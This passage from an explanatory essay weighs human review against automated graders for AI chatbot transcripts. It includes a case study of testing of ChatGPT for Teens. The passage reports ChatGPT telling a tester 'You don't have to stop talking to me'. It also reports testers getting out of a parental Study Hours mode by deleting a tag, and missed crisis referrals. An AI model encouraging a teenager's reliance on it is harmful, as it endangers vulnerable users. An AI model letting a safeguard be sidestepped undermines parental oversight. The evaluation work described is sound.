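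For medical, legal or financial advice, the reviewer needs to be qualified in the field and familiar with the rules where the user lives. Graders agreed no better than chance on whether regulated advice was safe, and a lay reviewer may accept whatever sounds competent. Experts are expensive, but their review is often still worth the money. If a review costs $50 and the grader's verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong, the review is worth its cost whenever an error would cost more than $500.

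Some judgements depend on facts about the user that the transcript doesn't contain. A diet of 1,400 calories a day might suit one adult but endanger someone who has been hospitalised for an eating disorder. Hiring more readers won't help, because they would all lack the same fact and step 3 would fail. It is better to pay someone who can, with permission, look at the user's records or ask the user. Moore and colleagues could rely on journalists who had investigated the events described in some of the logs, and on interviews with many of the participants. If nobody can find out, the right label is "cannot tell". Simulated conversations avoid the problem because the testers invented the user and know their whole history.

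When a published rate is based on only a few flags, people should read all of them. If a company reports ten severe conversations in a million, one false flag changes the rate by 10%, and reading all ten costs $50. Two people should label them independently, and at least one should have no stake in the result. They should also read some of the conversations the grader rated just below severe, because a few misses would change the rate as much as a few false alarms. The 0.076% figure for severe reality distortion is based on more flags, about 1,140, but reading a random hundred of them would have shown roughly what share were correct.

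Falsely accusing a named product of being unsafe damages the company and may drive people away from something useful, while false reassurance leaves users exposed. People should therefore read every conversation used to support such an accusation. These reviewers need to be experts in the alleged harm and independent of both the accuser and the company. The company should be able to see the evidence and respond to it.

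### The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to people aged 13 to 17. On October 7, Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, called it an "unacceptable risk". The nonprofit's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published the evidence in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

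Testers ran over 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts warranted a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named kind of professional or a general medical resource. The testers then recorded what each reply contained. The dispute shows which questions human labels can settle, although people did this scoring rather than an automated grader.

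The share of replies that named a hotline changed very differently from topic to topic:

| Topic of the prompt | Named a hotline before launch | Named a hotline after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| All 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |

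*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s in the same period. The reply and the testers' criticism could both be true. The number of displays could rise because more teenagers used ChatGPT, or because more of them asked about drugs, where hotlines became far more common. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would need to know what share of the conversations that warranted a hotline displayed one, and people would have to label a random sample of real conversations to find out. The testers' prompts can't supply that share either, because the testers chose them to cover many conditions rather than drawing them from teenagers' actual use.

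The most quoted finding is that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals. After teen mode launched, 74% of the 201 replies offered at least one crisis resource, so about 52 offered none. However, 94% encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult, up from 87%. If that counted as an adequate referral, at most 6% of replies would have failed. The drop from 77% to 74% in replies offering a crisis resource is only about six replies, which could easily be chance. The fall in hotlines is harder to attribute to chance, but the Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between rounds, so teen mode may not be the cause.

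The psychiatrists finalized their labels before seeing any replies, which is good practice, but the institute did not calculate how often its raters agreed. Psychiatrists who share a rubric can still disagree badly. Publishing each psychiatrist's label beside each reply would show how many of the 52 misses involved prompts that all three considered serious. The finding would be hard to dispute if that number were 45, but if it were 15, most of the argument would be about which prompts should count as serious.

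OpenAI's strongest objection concerns alerts to parents. The testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts, then discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI said that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete", and told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. The institute checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stands by its interpretation.

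Under that interpretation, alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. The only four alerts came from accounts with weeks of crisis conversations. But some of those accounts had also been linked for weeks, so we can't tell from the four alerts whether history or time since linking mattered. The accounts linked for more than three hours are the useful evidence. If there were six of them, for example, and none produced an alert, that would still be compatible with a 39% chance of an alert. Most parents would find even 39% far too low, so the failure may well be real, though its cause is uncertain. Timestamped transcripts would show which tests were valid and which eating-disorder tests came after September 10, when alerts for that topic went live. Only OpenAI's internal records could show whether its classifiers had detected the conversations and why they sent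 no alert.

The linking delay does not affect the hotline figures, because teenagers get the protected version of ChatGPT whether or not a parent has linked an account. It also does not affect the findings about how ChatGPT encourages teenagers to keep talking. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which summarizes reporting by TechCrunch, notes that OpenAI did not explain how its objections affected those findings. The transcripts are direct evidence for them. When a tester said that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Nobody disputes that ChatGPT wrote this, but people would still need a rubric to decide whether the reply is a failure.

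Testers spent seven days talking like young teenagers on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and ChatGPT never moved them to teen mode, even when they said they were 13. OpenAI told Fried that its system can take up to two weeks to estimate a user's age. The institute could repeat the test for three weeks, which could settle the argument about age.

During Study Hours, which a parent schedules, new ChatGPT chats start in a tutoring mode. Testers got out of the mode by deleting a tag from the message box, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment. The institute calls this a failed safeguard, while OpenAI says it made the mode flexible on purpose. Because both agree on what happened, transcripts can't settle their disagreement about what a parental control should do.

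### Objections to human review

Expert labels can serve as a standard where experts agree, even if they disagree on other transcripts. OpenAI's own clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Suppose three clinicians label 100 replies and all agree on 75 of them. If the grader's labels differ from theirs on 10 of those 75, its error rate is 13% on cases the experts consider clear. The developers can report that figure and separately show how the grader's and clinicians' labels were split on the other 25. Disagreement about an urgent individual case is a reason to ask a second expert.

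Automated graders are more consistent than people, who get tired and change their standards, so it makes sense to let the grader do most of the reading. But a grader repeats its mistakes throughout the transcripts it grades, whereas a careless reviewer mislabels at most the few hundred they read. The grader's consistency also makes human labels more valuable, because a team can use them to measure a stable bias once and apply the same correction for months.

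Stronger models may catch what people miss, and the judges in *Eval-Pair Matrix* were often right when they disagreed with the reference label. If reviewers mislabel one transcript in 200 and the grader only one in 1,000, about five out of six disagreements between them will be reviewers' errors. The team should then not automatically count a disagreement as the grader's mistake, but someone still has to recheck the evidence, since a disagreement alone doesn't show who is right.

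As automated graders improve and their errors become rarer, fewer individual transcripts will be worth a reviewer's time. But showing that errors are rare will take more human labels, about ten times as many for each tenfold drop in the false positive rate.

Privacy is the hardest objection to answer, because it can rule out reading conversations however useful the labels would be. A stranger reading someone's account of suicidal thoughts does harm that should be weighed against the benefits of review, and people who expect to be read may stop confiding. The alerts in ChatGPT for Teens involve the same conflict between useful detail and privacy. The Youth AI Safety Institute wants them to include the time and more detail about the conversation, while OpenAI deliberately limits the information parents receive.

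Developers can reduce the harm to users' privacy by removing names and other identifiers before anyone reads the transcripts. A nonprofit support group did this for some of the logs that Moore and colleagues studied. Developers can also read only the transcripts that users agree to share, as in the Ash study, but then the error rates apply only to those users.

Suppose 10% of the shop's customers agree to share their transcripts, and failures are equally common among the rest. The grader catches 90% of the 50 failures in the shared transcripts but only 60% of the 450 in the others, perhaps because customers with complicated complaints are less willing to share. Its sensitivity across all transcripts is therefore 63%, but reviewers would measure 90% even if they read all 10,000 shared transcripts.

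The bias can be much larger when people volunteer because something went wrong. Moore and colleagues found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages, but their participants had come forward to report harm, and the team excluded logs that showed no delusions. The figure applies only to those 19 people, not to chatbot users in general.

The shop can run its grader on both shared and private conversations without anyone reading the private transcripts, then compare flag rates, topics and conversation lengths. If private conversations are more often about refunds, it can give shared refund conversations more weight. If the groups still differ greatly after weighting, the shared group's error rates may not apply to everyone. Similar flag rates are weaker evidence that they do apply, because failures the grader misses barely affect flag rates. The shop could also find some of these missed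 failures by asking a random sample of all its customers a single question, such as whether their refund arrived.
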